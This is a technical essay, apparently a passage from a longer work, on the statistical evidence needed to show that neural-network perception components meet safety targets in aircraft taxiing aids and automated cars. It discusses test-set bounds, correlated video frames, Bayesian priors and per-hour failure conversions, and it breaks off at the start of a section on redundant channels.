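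Hoeffding's inequality is correct but loose here because it has to hold for every quantity between 0 and 1, including the result of a fair coin toss. A coin toss scored as 0 or 1 has a variance of 1/4. A network's error, scored the same way, has a variance of p(1 − p), which is about 2,500 times smaller when p = 10⁻⁴. In a sample of 30,000, the share of heads typically differs from one half by about 0.003, while the share of errors typically differs from p by about 0.00006. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the coin's variation in both cases. It requires 1/(2p) times as many inputs as the exact bound, so the gap widens as the target gets stricter. Showing that p < 10⁻⁹ takes 3 billion error-free inputs with the exact bound and 1.5 × 10¹⁸ with Hoeffding's inequality.

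Some researchers try to reduce the number of test inputs needed by assuming more about the network. *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) studies classifiers that calculate a score and decide by its sign. If the scores of one class follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a score on the wrong side of zero is Φ(−μ/σ). Günther and Liggesmeyer replace μ and σ with cautious limits calculated from the test data and add an allowance for the chance that these limits are wrong.

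In a simulation with 200 test points per class, the classifier was wrong on 3% of the points in one class, and Günther and Liggesmeyer's upper bound was 7.3%. The exact binomial bound for six errors in 200 is lower, about 5.8% at 95% confidence, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 7.3% already includes the confidence allowance. The normal curve would give a real advantage only for much rarer errors, but the result would then depend on the far tail of the curve, where the test has no data, as with RoMA. Günther and Liggesmeyer also applied the method to breast cancer samples, and the scores of the malignant samples passed a test for normality but those of the benign samples failed it.

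### A billion hours without a failure

The zero-error rule has the same form for operating time. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. For the aircraft ceiling of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

Two papers from 1993 made this limit well known. In the first, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. They calculated that testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units. The cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten units. Stopping after one failure also leaves a large chance of accepting a bad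 system or rejecting a good one.

The second paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), calculated what an assessor with no prior opinion about a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so an assessor who wants an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours must first see a billion. Littlewood and Strigini did not consider the 10⁻⁹ requirement unreasonable. Across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just meets it has a probability of about 0.1 of failing at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

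Faster testing could shorten the wait, since a frozen classifier can process recorded images much faster than a camera takes them. Butler and Finelli also considered this option. They calculated the expected test time by multiplying the time needed to test one input by the number of inputs in a mission, then dividing by the allowed failure probability. At 0.1 seconds per input, a control system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while a system that receives one input a day needs 1.32 years. They thought systems with infrequent inputs would usually take longer to process each one, and they pointed out that testers must also check whether each answer is right.

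For an image classifier, this last step takes the most work. If only one image an hour affected safety, 3 billion independent images would be enough, but labeling them at ten seconds each would take one person about 4,600 working years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short review of their paper after 20 years, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether an answer is right.

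Another approach is to repair the program after each failure and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after one fault was removed and 0.0008 after six were. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the mission target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini reported diminishing returns from testing a command and control system. Total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure when that mean reached 289 units, and about 70 times when it reached 1,054 units.

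Extrapolation is even less reliable for a learned classifier. A repair to an ordinary program usually changes a few lines, but retraining can change every weight, so the new network may misclassify images that the old one got right. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix to conventional software could make it worse by an unlimited amount, and that only a long run without failure could rule this out. After retraining, the count of error-free images has to restart at zero.

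A large fleet can provide the hours in service. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, accumulate 3 billion hours in about eight years. But the public is exposed to the risk before the evidence is available, and the evidence applies only if the weights stay the same and the operational profile does not drift.

Some engineers use these numbers to defend certification by process alone. Littlewood and Strigini described aviation practice as requiring a very low failure probability and then adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They preferred that designers avoid depending on software for such extreme reliability, and cited guidance for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A failure-free test of 30,000 demands can support that figure. According to Daniels and Tudor, IEC 61508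 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, but recognises that it is hard to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Demonstrating the limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour for SIL 4 functions in continuous use would take 34,000 years of failure-free testing.

In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini objected that other writers had credited them with a universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They had claimed only that showing a given failure probability with a given confidence requires a certain amount of evidence, so the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

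### Samples that nobody drew at random

All these calculations assume that the test inputs are random draws from the operational profile. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image collections are almost never random samples, and that making them larger cannot correct for this. Most collections come from internet searches or from photographers who fill a quota for each class, so some images are far more likely to be included than others.

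Their argument uses a formula from survey statistics. Let N be the number of images that the network could ever receive and n the number in the test set. Let σ² be the variance of the network's correctness over all N images, and let ρ be the correlation between an image's inclusion in the test set and the network's correctness on it. The expected squared error of the measured accuracy is then

MSE = E[ρ²] · ((N − 1)/n) · (1 − n/N) · σ².

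In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance. Goldman and Tsotsos suppose instead that ρ is about 0.1, which social scientists would call small, and that the test set contains half of all possible images. Since σ² is at most 1/4, the MSE is then at most about 1/400, so the typical error is at most about five percentage points. A random sample of 100 images would give the same bound. They conclude that with 10²⁰ possible images, an engineer would need 5 × 10¹⁹ of them to keep the typical error within five points.

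This figure depends on keeping ρ at 0.1 for every sample size, which is impossible. Goldman and Tsotsos give an upper limit for the average of ρ², which for small samples is n/(N − n). For a million images out of 10²⁰, this limit is about 10⁻¹⁴, whereas a correlation of 0.1 means ρ² = 0.01. The figure also uses σ² = 1/4, which describes a network that is right half the time. If the network is wrong on one image in 10,000, ρ cannot exceed about 0.01, even when the sample contains half of all images and leaves out every error. The requirement to collect half of all possible images therefore does not apply to a good detector.

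Goldman and Tsotsos are right that a larger test set does not correct for biased selection. Suppose that all of a detector's errors occur in low sun on wet roads, and that such images are five times rarer in the test set than on the road. The measured error rate will then be about a fifth of the error rate on the road, p, whether the test set has 30,000 images or 30 million. A test of 30,000 images with no errors would seem to show that p is below 10⁻⁴, but the correct bound would be 5 × 10⁻⁴. Goldman and Tsotsos mention a survey in which 250,000 people, not chosen at random, gave an estimate no better than ten random people would have given. They also cite a study in which networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did much worse on new test sets collected in the same way as the originals.

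For some systems, data from normal use can serve as a random sample. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a hospital, where every X-ray taken in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital if its X-rays change little from year to year. Extending the result to neighbouring hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar. Engineers could similarly sample vehicle data by saving camera images at random moments during ordinary journeys. The sample would represent those vehicles, routes and months, regardless of how many images the cameras could have taken. This answers the objection for an existing fleet, but developers of a new product have no fleet to record.

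Deliberately adding difficult images does not make up for a missing random sample either. Take the three regions of daylight, rain or dusk, and low sun, with weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If a test finds no errors in 10,000 images from each, any remaining errors could all be in daylight, where the error share could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁴. The bound on p is then 0.90 × 3 × 10⁻⁴ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁴ for 30,000 random images without errors. Extra images from rare conditions are very useful for finding errors, but if they replace ordinary images, a test that finds no errors gives a weaker bound.

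### Repeated frames, wrong labels and reused test sets

Test images taken from video are often not independent. Suppose the 30,000 test images are 300 clips of 100 successive frames. If the network is right on the first frame of a clip, it will probably be right on the rest, so the other 99 frames add little evidence. A safe calculation therefore treats each clip as one observation. If the network makes no errors on 300 independent clips, the share of all such clips that contain an error is below 1% with 95% confidence, and p cannot exceed that share. This bound is 100 times higher than the one for 30,000 separate scenes. Clips that one car recorded on one sunny afternoon are not independent either, so the number of independent observations may be closer to the number of days and places.

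Wrong labels also limit what a test set can show. If a share η of the labels is wrong, Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case and raise the bound to p_U + η. In their example, one wrong label in a thousand lowers the permitted number of misses from 148 to 63. If η is larger than the target, even a perfect result on any number of images cannot show that the classifier meets it.

Annotators can check every image on which the network and the label disagree, which takes little work when errors are rare. But this misses images on which both are wrong in the same way, for instance because a sign is almost invisible in both the network's input and the annotator's view. The zero-error rule also applies to the labels. To show that fewer than one in a million labels are wrong, someone would have to check 3 million of them against a more reliable source and find no mistakes.

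A monitor that warns when the network's answer is doubtful can recover some of the lost margin. In Kläs and colleagues' example, the network makes dangerous errors on about 200 of the 100,000 images, and the monitor catches 85 of these errors, or 42%. At 99.99% confidence, they credit the monitor with only 30%. This raises the permitted failure probability of the network itself from 0.0015 to 0.0021, with the allowance for use outside the intended scope included. They advise against taking numerical credit for programs that recognise unfamiliar images, since no test set can show what share of the images outside the scope such a program would catch.

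Developers can also weaken the evidence from a test set by using it too often. Suppose they have 20 candidate networks, all with p = 10⁻⁴, and test each on 30,000 images. Each has a 5% chance of making no errors. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one network makes no errors is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the developers will naturally choose that one. They can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates M, which gives n = ln(M/δ)/p. For 20 candidates this is 60,000 images, and for 1,000 it is 99,000.

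The correction takes little effort, but it works only if the developers fix the list of candidates before they see any results. If they look at the missed images and retrain the network on them, the test set becomes part of the training data. If the retrained network then makes no errors on those images, that is no evidence that it will be right on others. Kläs and colleagues therefore require test data that developers have not used to train or optimise the model.

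### Bounds calculated from the training data

*Generalisation bounds* from learning theory need no separate test set. Kaindl and Kramer give the usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every network h in a set H of possible networks:

true error of h ≤ training error of h + f(H, D, δ),

where D is the training set and f is the gap. The gap has to be large enough to cover every network that training could have produced, because training deliberately chooses one that does well on D.

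The simplest version applies Hoeffding's inequality to each network in H and divides δ among them. For n training images,

f = √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

where |H| is the number of networks in the set. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With a million training images, f is about 3.3. The bound then says that the error probability is below 3.3, which is true of any probability. Reducing the gap to 10⁻⁴ would take about 10¹⁵ images.

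Newer bounds replace ln|H| with measures of the trained network's complexity. Kaindl and Kramer describe one that depends on how far a network can be compressed. Its values were orders of magnitude above the measured errors, but it ranked networks in roughly the right order, so they suggest that such bounds could help developers choose between candidates. In a large comparison they cite, measures based on how little perturbing the weights changes the training error seemed the most promising.

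Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues warn in *MLEAP Final Report*, a 2024 study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A network that scores better on such a measure tends to do worse on new data.

These bounds add little for an engineer who has a fresh test set. The network is already frozen when the test begins, so H contains one network, ln|H| is zero, and the formula above reduces to Hoeffding's inequality. The exact binomial bound is tighter. One of the aviation study's targets was 95% accuracy for a system that finds damage on aircraft. Under the exact bound, 59 random images with no errors are enough to show an error probability below 5% with 95% confidence.

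Generalisation bounds also share the main weakness of test sets, since they assume that the training images come from the same distribution as the images in use. Kaindl and Kramer propose retraining with more data, especially unusual cases and near misses, until the bound is low enough, but they recognise that adding such cases may break this assumption. Galibert and colleagues tested a range of methods for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative. None could isolate even a few of the factors that matter, and all required expert interpretation.

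### Adding evidence from outside the test

Bayesian methods let an engineer combine a test with other knowledge, such as experience with similar networks. The engineer describes the beliefs held before the test as a probability distribution for p, called the *prior*. Bayes' theorem then gives the distribution after the test, the *posterior*. If the prior treats all values of p as equally likely, n error-free inputs give

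Pr(p ≤ b) = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹.

For b = 10⁻⁴ and 95% confidence, the engineer needs 29,955 images, one fewer than in the classical calculation. A Bayesian test therefore needs far fewer images only if the prior already reflects strong evidence.

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini showed how strongly an assessor must believe in a program's reliability before testing it. Suppose the assessor wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. With the simplest prior of the kind they used, the assessor must already believe that the median time to failure is 999,000 hours, because 1,000 hours of testing without a failure raises that median by only 1,000 hours.

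A development method's record can also justify some confidence in the next system built with it. If all n systems built with the method have met their targets, and the assessor started with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next system will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the next system will miss its target. The figure assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure similarity between software systems.

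Few engineers can justify a complete prior. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the parts they can justify, and gives the worst result over all priors consistent with those parts. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to find the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound b. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the conservative results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the engineer specifies more of the prior.

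Suppose the engineer can defend only the statement that p is at most ε with probability θ. The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε, and the rest just above b, where the network would be unacceptable but the test has the best chance of missing it. After n error-free inputs, the confidence that p ≤ b is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ ].

With ε = 10⁻⁵ and b = 10⁻⁴, an engineer who starts with θ = 0.9 reaches 95% confidence after about 8,300 images. With θ = 0.5 the test needs 32,700 images, and with θ = 0.1 it needs 57,100. Compared with the classical calculation, good prior evidence can shorten the test by about 70%, but an engineer who starts with θ = 0.5 or lower needs more images. If b is smaller than ε, the worst-case confidence is zero however long the test runs, because all the probability θ could lie between b and ε.

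If the evidence for θ comes from earlier networks that reached p ≤ 10⁻⁵, showing this for each of them takes about 300,000 error-free images at 95% confidence. Testing them only to save 22,000 images on the next network would not be worthwhile. Relying on them makes sense if the evidence already exists from their use on similar roads and they were trained with a similar recipe.

The conservative approach can also account for doubts about whether the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes more cautious reliability claims to reflect these doubts, whereas the standard calculation assumes independence. It also mentions earlier work by Salako that bounds the reliability of a binary classifier from its past performance. None of these methods identifies the conditions missing from the test images.

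Assessors can have a kind of prior evidence for conventional software that they lack for a learned classifier. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini argue that reviews, proofs and fault removal are mainly evidence that a program may contain no faults, so that p is exactly zero. An assessor who gives this a probability of one half can claim at least a one-half chance that the program will never fail, however many inputs it receives. The probability that p is exactly zero for a perception network is practically zero. Even if p is only 10⁻⁵, the network has about a one in 22,000 chance of processing a million independent inputs without an error.

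## From errors per image to failures per hour

Most safety objectives are ceilings per hour, whereas the error probability p applies to a single input. To compare the two, an engineer has to count demands, the occasions on which the safety function is needed:

failures per hour = demands per hour × probability that a demand is missed.

If a car passes ten stop signs an hour and its detector misses one sign in 10,000, the function fails 10 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³ times an hour, or once in 1,000 hours of driving. The number of signs per hour depends on the roads, but the miss rate per sign is harder to estimate because the camera photographs each sign many times and p is the error probability for a single image.

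### Frames, episodes and demands

One shortcut for estimating errors per hour is to multiply p, the probability of error per frame, by the number of frames per hour. At 30 frames a second, a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour. With p = 10⁻⁶, the network would be wrong on 0.108 frames an hour, or about one every nine hours. By this estimate, p would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴ to meet the aircraft ceiling of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

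The network averages 0.108 wrong frames an hour, but a wrong frame is not by itself a failure. Errors cluster in time, and if the average run of errors lasts 30 frames, the network has 0.108 / 30 = 0.0036 episodes of error an hour, or one every 278 hours.

An episode does harm only if something depends on the classifier's answer at the time. Suppose p is the probability of a miss on an image that contains a sign, and the car passes ten signs an hour, each in view for four seconds. Only 1,200 frames an hour can then contain a miss. The same p of 10⁻⁶ gives 0.0012 wrong frames and 0.00004 episodes an hour, and even a one-second gap in a four-second view may not matter. This calculation requires p to be measured on images with signs. If p were instead the share of errors among all 108,000 frames, and every error were a missed sign, the miss probability on images with signs would be 90 times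 higher than p.

### Rules that need several wrong frames

The conversion also depends on how many wrong frames it takes to cause a failure, because designers rarely let a single frame decide. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, gives three formulas for the conversion. They are for a network that predicts a number and counts as wrong when its error exceeds a set tolerance, but the counting is the same for a classifier. A network that produces f outputs a second produces N = 3,600·f outputs an hour.

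- If one error causes the failure, the probability of failure in an hour is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.
- If k errors in a row cause it, the probability is (N/k)·pᵏ.
- If m errors within a window of n outputs cause it, the probability is about N times the binomial probability of m or more errors in n outputs.

With p = 10⁻⁶ and 30 outputs a second, the first formula gives 0.10. The second formula, for three errors in a row, gives 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is far below the strictest aircraft ceiling. With the second formula, a p of 3 × 10⁻⁵ would still meet that ceiling. A test of 100,000 random images without an error can support that value of p.

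This result assumes that successive outputs are independent. If a wrong frame is instead followed by another wrong frame nine times out of ten, runs of wrong frames last ten frames on average. There are then 0.0108 runs an hour, and 81% of them reach three frames. The failure rate is about 0.009 per hour, more than 200 billion times the figure from the formula. Dalla Corte leaves these formulas out of the thesis's main procedure because they rely on such strong assumptions, and lists correlation over time among the uncertainties that an applicant should analyse.

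Counting every wrong frame as a failure overestimates a network's failure rate, but when a failure requires several errors, treating frames as independent underestimates the rate by a much larger factor.

### Twelve frames for one No Entry sign

The aircraft braking aid that detects No Entry signs is the most fully worked example of the conversion in aviation. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues published the original study, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, in 2024, and Pai revised the calculation a year later. The network checks each frame for a sign, and a simple program counts the detections in a group of 12 frames. The system warns the crew if the count reaches a threshold.

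The number of frames depends on the aircraft's stopping distance. Pai lists a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.43 metres a second), a pilot reaction time of three seconds, a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. The aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes. This leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign, so 12 frames correspond to about ten frames a second.

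The objective starts from the ceiling of 10⁻³ per flight hour for a minor failure condition. The earlier study allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the network fails to confirm. It assumed an average flight of four hours with two No Entry signs, so it halved the allotment to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this as a limit per taxi operation, but the halving makes it a limit per sign. Two signs in four hours are 0.5 demands an hour, so this limit allows 0.5 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴ missed alerts an hour, a tenth of the ceiling.

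Pai requires at least 6 detections among the 12 frames, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more frames. If each frame is an independent trial with miss probability p,

Pr(sign missed) = Σ C(12, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed over m = 7, 8, …, 12.

This sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124, the largest tolerable miss probability per frame. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the objective. A network that misses one frame in ten is not very good by current standards, but with the counting rule the probability of a miss is 2,000 times lower than it is for a single frame.

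The tolerable miss probability per frame also depends on the detection threshold, rising to about 0.17 if 5 detections are required and falling to about 0.083 if 7 are. (Pai reads slightly higher values, 0.177 and 0.087, from a graph.) A lower threshold also makes false alarms more likely, but Pai assumes that the airport contains nothing the network could mistake for a No Entry sign. Pai concedes that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

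The requirements also include a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each group of frames. This equals the mean plus one standard deviation of the number of misses in 12 frames with p = 0.1, divided by 12, since (1.2 + 1.04) / 12 ≈ 0.187. Three misses in 12 frames exceed this ratio. Even if misses are independent, a network that just meets the requirement of 0.1 has three or more misses for 11% of signs, so it would often break the ratio rule if testers applied it to every group.

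For the size of the test, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality in its two-sided form,

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The tolerance ε is half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, which is 0.012, and δ is 10⁻³. This gives ln(2,000) / 0.000288, or 26,393 independent images. Pai notes that this number is pessimistic and that a normal approximation would require fewer images, about 6,800 with the same δ and ε. Pai chose δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, although δ is the chance of a misleading test and the objective limits missed signs.

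The original study set looser requirements. According to Pai, it used a Poisson distribution, allowed a miss probability of 0.19 per frame and required only 5 detections. A Poisson distribution approximates a binomial one well when there are many trials and each event is rare, but here there are only 12 frames and a miss probability of 0.19. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged that the binomial distribution is more precise. With their settings, the binomial distribution gives a probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ of missing a sign, twice the objective.

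The same kind of network can serve in more demanding roles. The slides of the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *Case Study* describe three versions of a runway sign classifier built around one vision network. The first only announces signs and has development assurance level D. The second can also make an emergency stop, which the pilot can override, and has level C, the level for major failures. The third supports fully autonomous ground operations and has level A or B.

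The ceiling for a major failure is 100 times lower than for a minor one, which would reduce the objective to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per sign. Under the independence assumption, the network could meet this objective with a miss probability of about 0.06 per frame. The error rate would then have to fall by less than half for a hundredfold improvement in safety, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

### When the twelve frames are nearly the same picture

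During the 1.2 seconds, the aircraft's distance from the sign falls from 85 to 66 metres, and the sign grows by less than a third in the image. The sun, the rain, the dirt on the lens and any damage to the sign stay the same. A network that misses the sign in the first frame is therefore likely to miss it in the second.

The *beta-binomial model* adds this effect to the calculation. Each sign gets its own miss probability, drawn from a beta distribution with an average of 0.1, and the 12 frames are independent only once that probability is fixed. Some signs are then easy throughout and others hard throughout. If ρ is the correlation between misses in two frames of the same sign, the distribution has the parameters a = 0.1(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = 0.9(1 − ρ)/ρ, and

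Pr(m misses) = C(12, m) · B(m + a, 12 − m + b) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function. For ρ = 0.1, a is 0.9 and b is 8.1. The table adds up the probabilities for 7 to 12 misses. The last column assumes 0.5 signs per flight hour, and the ceiling for the whole failure condition is 10⁻³.

| Correlation ρ | Probability of missing a sign | Compared with the objective | Missed signs per flight hour |
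|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent frames) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 times | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 times | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 times | 4.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.5 | 0.073 | 360 times | 0.036 |
| 1 (identical frames) | 0.1 | 500 times | 0.05 |

The miss probability per frame is 0.1 in every row. A correlation of 0.01 uses up nearly all the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, and at a correlation of 0.1 the network alone exceeds the limit for the whole failure condition. Meeting the objective at that correlation would require a miss probability per frame just under 0.009, about eleven times stricter than the requirement.

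These figures do not depend much on the choice of the beta distribution. Suppose 1% of signs stand in glare, where the network misses 90% of frames, and it misses 9.2% of frames for all other signs. The average miss rate is still 0.1, and the correlation is about 0.07. The system misses almost every sign in glare, so it misses about 1% of all signs, 50 times the objective. The objective allows one missed sign in 5,000, so any condition that makes the network fail for the whole 1.2 seconds must affect fewer signs than that.

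The failure rate can be even higher than it is with identical frames. A network that missed exactly 7 of the 12 frames for 17% of signs, and none for the rest, would also have an average miss probability of 0.1 per frame, but it would fail on 17% of signs. In general, a miss probability of p per frame guarantees only that the system fails on at most 12p/7 of signs. Guaranteeing the objective without any assumption about correlation would require p to be at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 860 times stricter than the requirement of 0.1.

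### Pai's defence of the independence assumption

Pai recognises that the frames are not independent but keeps the binomial formula, arguing that it is used only to set requirements. Testers must then check the finished component with correlated data and may not use the formula to show that the component meets those requirements.

This defence works for one requirement, the first on Pai's list, which is that the probability of missing a sign must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴. Testers can check this without knowing how errors are correlated between frames, because counting missed signs over complete approaches already includes the effect of that correlation. If the system misses no signs in about 15,000 independent approaches, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. At two signs a flight, that is 7,500 flights, or 180,000 frames.

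The defence is weaker for the single-frame requirement. Pai argues that random behaviour lies between a component that is always right and one that is always wrong, so a component that meets the specified requirements will meet the safety objective. But a network that misses one sign in ten in every frame, and detects the others in every frame, has a miss probability of exactly 0.1 per frame. It meets the single-frame requirement but misses signs 500 times more often than the safety objective allows.

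A network can also fail the frame requirement and still be safe. Suppose it always misses the sign in the first four frames, when the sign is smallest, and detects it in the other eight. Its miss probability per frame is 0.33, but the system confirms every sign. Developers can use 0.1 as a rough target early in a project, but meeting it is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the objective.

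The sample of 26,393 images has the same limitation. If the images were collected in complete groups of 12, they would cover about 2,200 approaches. Even if the system confirmed every sign, the upper confidence bound on the probability of missing a sign would be 1.4 × 10⁻³, seven times the objective. If each image instead came from a different scene, the images would be independent, as Hoeffding's inequality requires, but they would not show whether misses persist from one frame to the next.

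### Hazards on a motorway

The taxiing aircraft meets one No Entry sign every two hours, whereas a car on a busy road faces demands all the time. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, a study by Intel and Mobileye, calculate the collision rate of an automated vehicle from the other direction. They start with the rate of perception errors and multiply it by the probability that the vehicle is in a situation where such an error causes a collision:

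λ = λ₁·s₁ + λ₂·s₂.

The first term covers errors that make the situation look more dangerous than it is, such as a false alarm, and the second covers errors that make it look safer, such as a missed vehicle. λ₁ and λ₂ are the error rates, and s₁ and s₂ are the probabilities of being in a situation where each kind of error is dangerous. Oboril and colleagues extend the sum with separate terms for different road types and speed ranges.

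In this approach, an error counts only if it changes the vehicle's decision. In a line of traffic, this happens when the real gap to the car in front is shorter than the required safe distance but the perceived gap is longer. An object the system misses completely is treated as infinitely far away. A ten-centimetre error in an ample gap therefore does not affect the failure rate.

On the motorways studied, false alarms matter much less than misses. At 130 km/h, a false alarm that makes the car brake hard for one second can cause a severe collision only if the following car is less than 20 metres behind.

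Oboril and colleagues assume that human drivers have one severe accident per 10⁵ hours, and set a target ten times better, 10⁶ hours between collisions. From recordings of German motorway traffic, they calculate that the perception error rate must be below 10⁻⁵, which implies that about one error in ten coincides with a dangerous situation. They also cite a study of motorway driving that found a relevant situation 45% of the time, which would lower the limit to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

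The product is valid only if errors and dangerous situations occur independently, as Oboril and colleagues assume. Heavy spray, for example, can shorten the safe gap and hide the car in front at once. If a tenth of driving time is dangerous and errors are five times as frequent then as at other times, the same overall error rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour gives a mean time between collisions of 280,000 hours, compared with a million under independence.

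In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (2022), Popov, Buerkle and colleagues at City, University of London and Intel mention this possible link between hazards and perception errors. Their own calculation starts from the demand. They extracted more than 16,000 hazards from the same motorway recordings, restricted to speeds of 100 to 130 km/h. They defined a hazard as a moment when two cars would collide within five seconds if the front one braked and the rear one accelerated moderately.

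In the data, hazards occurred at a rate of 197.4 per hour of hazard-free driving, or one for every 18 seconds without a hazard. An average hazard lasted about four seconds, so a car meets roughly 160 per hour of driving, including the time spent in hazards. In the model, the vehicle either recognises a hazard at once or overlooks it. If it overlooks the hazard, it may recognise it late, the hazard may pass without harm, or an accident may follow.

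If the vehicle overlooks one hazard in 10,000, it overlooks 0.016 an hour. In Popov and colleagues' settings, an overlooked hazard leads to an accident with a probability of roughly 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, mostly because the vehicle recognises it too late. The accident rate is therefore about 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. Over 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of non-stop driving, the full model gives an accident probability of almost 2%. If the vehicle overlooks five hazards in 10,000, the probability is 8%. Popov and colleagues cite an estimate that real perception systems overlook about one hazard in 100, and scaling the calculation to that rate gives a probability above 80%.

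They conclude that even the better results are worse than the record of human drivers, who travel hundreds of millions of kilometres between fatal accidents and several million between injuries. But 9,100 hours at these speeds is about a million kilometres, so a probability of 2% corresponds to one accident in more than 50 million kilometres. That is between the two human figures, so whether it is better or worse than human driving depends on how severe the modelled accidents are.

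Frequent demands also require the rest of the vehicle to be very reliable. In 9,100 hours the car meets about 1.5 million hazards. Even if it recognises every one, its safety monitor must still brake or steer in response. If one hazard in a million still ends in an accident, the expected number of accidents is about 1.5, and the probability of at least one is around 0.8 under the model. On the taxiway, with one sign every two hours, the same failure probability per demand would mean an average of one failure every two million hours.

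To reach one accident in a million hours of motorway driving, Oboril and colleagues allow 10⁻⁵ perception errors an hour, while the settings of Popov and colleagues allow about 0.008 overlooked hazards an hour, some 800 times as many. The difference comes mainly from what each study counts, so an error rate per hour means little without a definition of the demand. Oboril and colleagues count an error only if it changes the vehicle's decision, and a situation as dangerous only if an error in it will cause a collision. Popov and colleagues count every close approach as a hazard, and nearly all of these end harmlessly even when the vehicle overlooks them.

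Popov and colleagues also measured how long errors last by running a standard object detector on a public set of laser-scanner recordings. The average miss lasted between a handful of frames and about 50, which is direct evidence that errors on successive frames are correlated. In their model, however, the accident curves barely changed across average durations of 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 seconds, or with delays ten times longer.

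That result follows because the model uses a fixed probability that an overlooked hazard ends in an accident, whether the vehicle overlooks the hazard for half a second or for ten. At 120 km/h a car travels 33 metres every second, so a longer delay should make a collision more likely. Popov and colleagues had no suitable data for these accident probabilities, so they tried a range of plausible values. To replace the guesses, engineers would need recordings of hazards from first sight to closest approach, with the network's output for every frame.

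## Redundancy, repair and other hardware reliability methods applied to a network

When a hardware part fails more often than its safety objective allows, engineers usually add a second one as a backup, compare two units continuously, replace units before they wear out, or choose a sturdier type from a handbook. Each method relies on assumptions about how parts fail, and most of these assumptions do not hold for a frozen network.

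### Two channels and the errors they share

Suppose a car has two sign detectors that each miss one sign in a thousand, and it reacts if either reports a sign. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same sign with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. Independence also reduces the testing needed, because about 3,000 signs without a miss support a miss rate of 10⁻³ for each detector, whereas supporting 10⁻⁶ by testing the pair directly would take about 3 million.

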